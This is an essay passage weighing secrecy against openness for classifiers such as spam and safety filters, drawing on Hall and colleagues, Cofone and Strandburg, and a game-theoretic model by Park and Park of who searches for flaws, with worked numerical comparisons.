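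People subject to a classifier's decisions have their own reasons for wanting to see the rule. The European Union's AI Act gives them some rights to an explanation, according to Hall and colleagues. If a system predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, a clerk may have mistyped his number of earlier arrests. The prisoner can spot the error only if he knows that the system uses this number and can see the figure on file. Disclosure he sought in his own interest then also makes the decision more accurate.

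Cofone and Strandburg therefore recommend choosing which parts of a system to disclose, rather than disclosing all or nothing. A bank could explain how it uses repayment records while hiding its checks for forged documents. Reddit similarly published most of its ranking code but withheld the part that disguises vote counts, to hinder automated accounts.

They also warn that operators have their own interests. An operator who fears gaming can look for better proxies or keep the existing ones secret. Secrecy is often cheaper for the operator, but much of the harm falls on the people the classifier misjudges. An operator's claim that disclosure would lead to gaming may be true, but it may also reflect a decision not to pay for a better classifier.

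### False confidence and slower repairs

Secrecy can also mislead the operator. If few attacks succeed against a hidden filter, the filter may be strong, or it may be weak but not yet closely studied. The two cases look the same in the operator's records until the details leak. Hall and colleagues consider reliance on secrecy risky at best and a source of false security at worst.

A defender who trusts a secret classifier because nobody has demonstrated a successful attack is making a mistake similar to one that organisations made with supposedly anonymous data. Specialists had long doubted that removing names was enough, but companies such as AOL and Netflix still published records of their users' behaviour, and researchers identified some of the people in them. Organisations took the risk seriously only after these demonstrations. Unlike a secret classifier, the data were already public,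 and nobody could withdraw them.

Outside researchers demonstrate some of a classifier's weaknesses, and secrecy gives them less to examine. For instance, nobody outside Apple could test the unpublished second check that was supposed to catch NeuralHash's errors. According to Hall and colleagues, the terms of service of many prominent AI products also forbid or discourage the work needed to find weaknesses, and some developers have told researchers to remove parts of their findings.

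Less scrutiny can also mean slower repairs. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately, gives the developer time to fix it and then publishes the details. Many companies pay for these reports. Publication warns users and helps other developers avoid the same mistake. A company that discourages reports may first learn of a flaw from an attack.

Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's warning that publishing code improves security only if people study it and developers fix what they find. They add that an AI system that optimizes for a measurable target can become less useful when people know the target, because they begin to aim at the measure itself. They know of no good parallel in computer security, so experience in that field doesn't settle how much of a classifier an operator should reveal.

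### A model of who looks for flaws

The case for scrutiny rests mostly on experience. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, try to support it with game theory. In their model, good searchers report the flaws they find, and bad searchers exploit or sell them. Bad searchers tend to value a flaw more, because criminals can often earn far more from it than a company would pay for a report.

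Each searcher chooses one system to examine. Open systems cost nothing to examine, while closed ones have an entry cost, k. The first person to find a flaw in a system wins it. If n people examine the same system, searcher i wins with probability

w(sᵢ) / (w(s₁) + … + w(sₙ)),

where s is a searcher's skill and w is a number that rises with skill. Good and bad searchers have the same range of skills, so any difference in the results comes from their motives.

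The simplest version has one open system, one closed system and two searchers. A closed system offers less competition, but it is worth choosing only if

V · (p_closed − p_open) > k,

where V is the searcher's reward and the p's are his chances of winning. Suppose the entry cost is 2, and a flaw is worth 10 to a bad searcher and 4 to a good one. The bad searcher will choose the closed system if it improves his chances by more than 20 percentage points, but the good one needs an improvement of more than 50 points. If the improvement is 30 points, only the bad searcher pays to enter. Secrecy has filtered out the person who would have reported the flaw.

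In the model, secrecy can still keep a system safe if the system is hidden well enough that the entry cost exceeds half of what a flaw is worth to a bad searcher, because the system may then not be worth examining. Park and Park consider very high entry costs unrealistic, however, because people have long found flaws in closed products.

The general version has many searchers with varying motivation z, and a flaw in a system of value V is worth z·V to each of them. Suppose there are about 100 equally skilled searchers, 20 of them bad, and both systems have a value of 1. Suppose also that motivation is exponentially distributed, with a mean of 2 for bad searchers and 1 for good ones, one of the cases Park and Park examine. With an entry cost of 1, only searchers whose motivation exceeds about 4.1 choose the closed system.

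| System | Bad searchers | Good searchers | Chance that a bad searcher wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 17.4 | 78.7 | 18% |
| Closed | 2.6 | 1.3 | 65% |

Far fewer people examine a closed system than an open one, but two thirds of those who do are attackers. The other well-intentioned people leave it alone because, for them, reporting a flaw isn't worth the effort of gaining access.

Park and Park prove that in every equilibrium, where no searcher would gain by switching, the winner of an open system is more likely to be good than the winner of a closed one. This compares only systems in which somebody finds a flaw. They also prove that a closed system is more likely overall to fall to a bad searcher if there are enough searchers and bad searchers are clearly more common among the most highly motivated. They extend the result to any finite number of open and closed systems.

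Park and Park estimated how many searchers would be enough if 20% of them were bad. The answers ranged from 6 to 4,303. Six are enough if good searchers are on average half as motivated as bad ones, skill matters little and the entry cost is low. The estimate rises to 4,303 if good searchers are 95% as motivated, skill matters a great deal and the entry cost is high. In a middling case, the answer was 16. They computed these cautious upper bounds with ChatGPT and then checked them with a separate program.

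The theorem depends on at least some good searchers being able to examine open systems at no cost. If examination has even a small cost for everyone, the result may fail when the number of searchers grows without limit, though Park and Park expect it to hold for realistic numbers.

### Whether the model fits a classifier

In Park and Park's model, a system is safer if a good searcher finds the flaw first. This makes sense if the developer can then repair the flaw. A programmer can often remove a bug in ordinary software with a few lines of code, but the inputs that fool a classifier rarely come from a single bug. Training on one altered message may leave thousands of similar ones that still fool the classifier. The model doesn't cover what happens after a discovery.

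To see how much depends on repair, suppose also that when a repair fails, a bad searcher eventually exploits the flaw that the good one reported. The table gives the chance that somebody exploits each system.

| How often repairs succeed | Closed system | Open system |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 65% | 18% |
| Half the time | 81% | 59% |
| Never | 98% | 100% |

The open system keeps a useful advantage over the secret one if half the repairs succeed. If none do, it becomes slightly worse than the secret one, because somebody is certain to examine it. An operator can estimate how often repairs succeed on their own classifier by retraining it on reported attacks and then testing it with new attacks designed for the retrained version.

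Some weaknesses of classifiers are as easy to repair as ordinary bugs. Proofpoint could remove its scores from e-mail headers, and Google could change the threshold at which Chrome consulted its servers. The model fits flaws like these well because they are in the software around the classifier. It fits the decision boundary less well, especially if attackers do not compete to be first. Two spammers can evade the same filter with different messages, and the first one's success does not prevent the second's.

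The model also assumes that starting to look for flaws is equally hard for people who would report them and people who would exploit them, but an operator can change that. Anthropic kept the weights of its classifiers secret but paid people to attack them and arranged for government institutes to test them. Such arrangements make the search easier for people likely to report a flaw and leave it hard for others. They may provide some of the benefit of openness, although the operator chooses who takes part and may overlook a capable outsider.

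Automation could change the balance again. Park and Park report that AI tools now find software flaws faster than developers can check and fix them. They suggest this could strengthen their conclusion, because good searchers may lose interest if nobody acts on their reports. But if fewer repairs succeed, finding a flaw first also helps less, which reduces the advantage of an open system.

### Secrecy as an extra layer

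Most of the disagreement about secrecy narrows once it is clear what the secret is supposed to do. Hall and colleagues criticize obscurity as false security only when it is the main protection, not one measure among many.

US official practice allows both openness and secrecy. NIST, the US standards institute, chooses new cryptographic methods through public competitions. It requires a full public description of every candidate, and anyone may try to break them. Companies then build the winning methods into products whose wider design they often keep secret. That secrecy can help protect a product, but the product's encryption does not depend on it.

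Officials sometimes rely more heavily on secrecy when no public method would work. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold law-enforcement techniques, and also guidelines whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to help people circumvent the law. The exemption is based on the risk that a leak could do harm, and it doesn't show that a hidden technique would still work if people knew about it.

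A defender choosing between two filters can put a number on the difference. Suppose that 5% of determined spammers get past filter A while its details are secret and 10% after a leak. Filter B is better while secret, at 2%, but lets 90% through after a leak. If p is the share of the time during which attackers have the details, the average rates are

A: 5 + 5p  and  B: 2 + 88p,

in per cent. Filter B is the better choice only if p is below 3/83, or about 3.6%, which is 13 days a year. The operator of B would have to notice a leak and replace the filter within two weeks, and the replacement would have to differ enough from the old one that the leaked details no longer helped.
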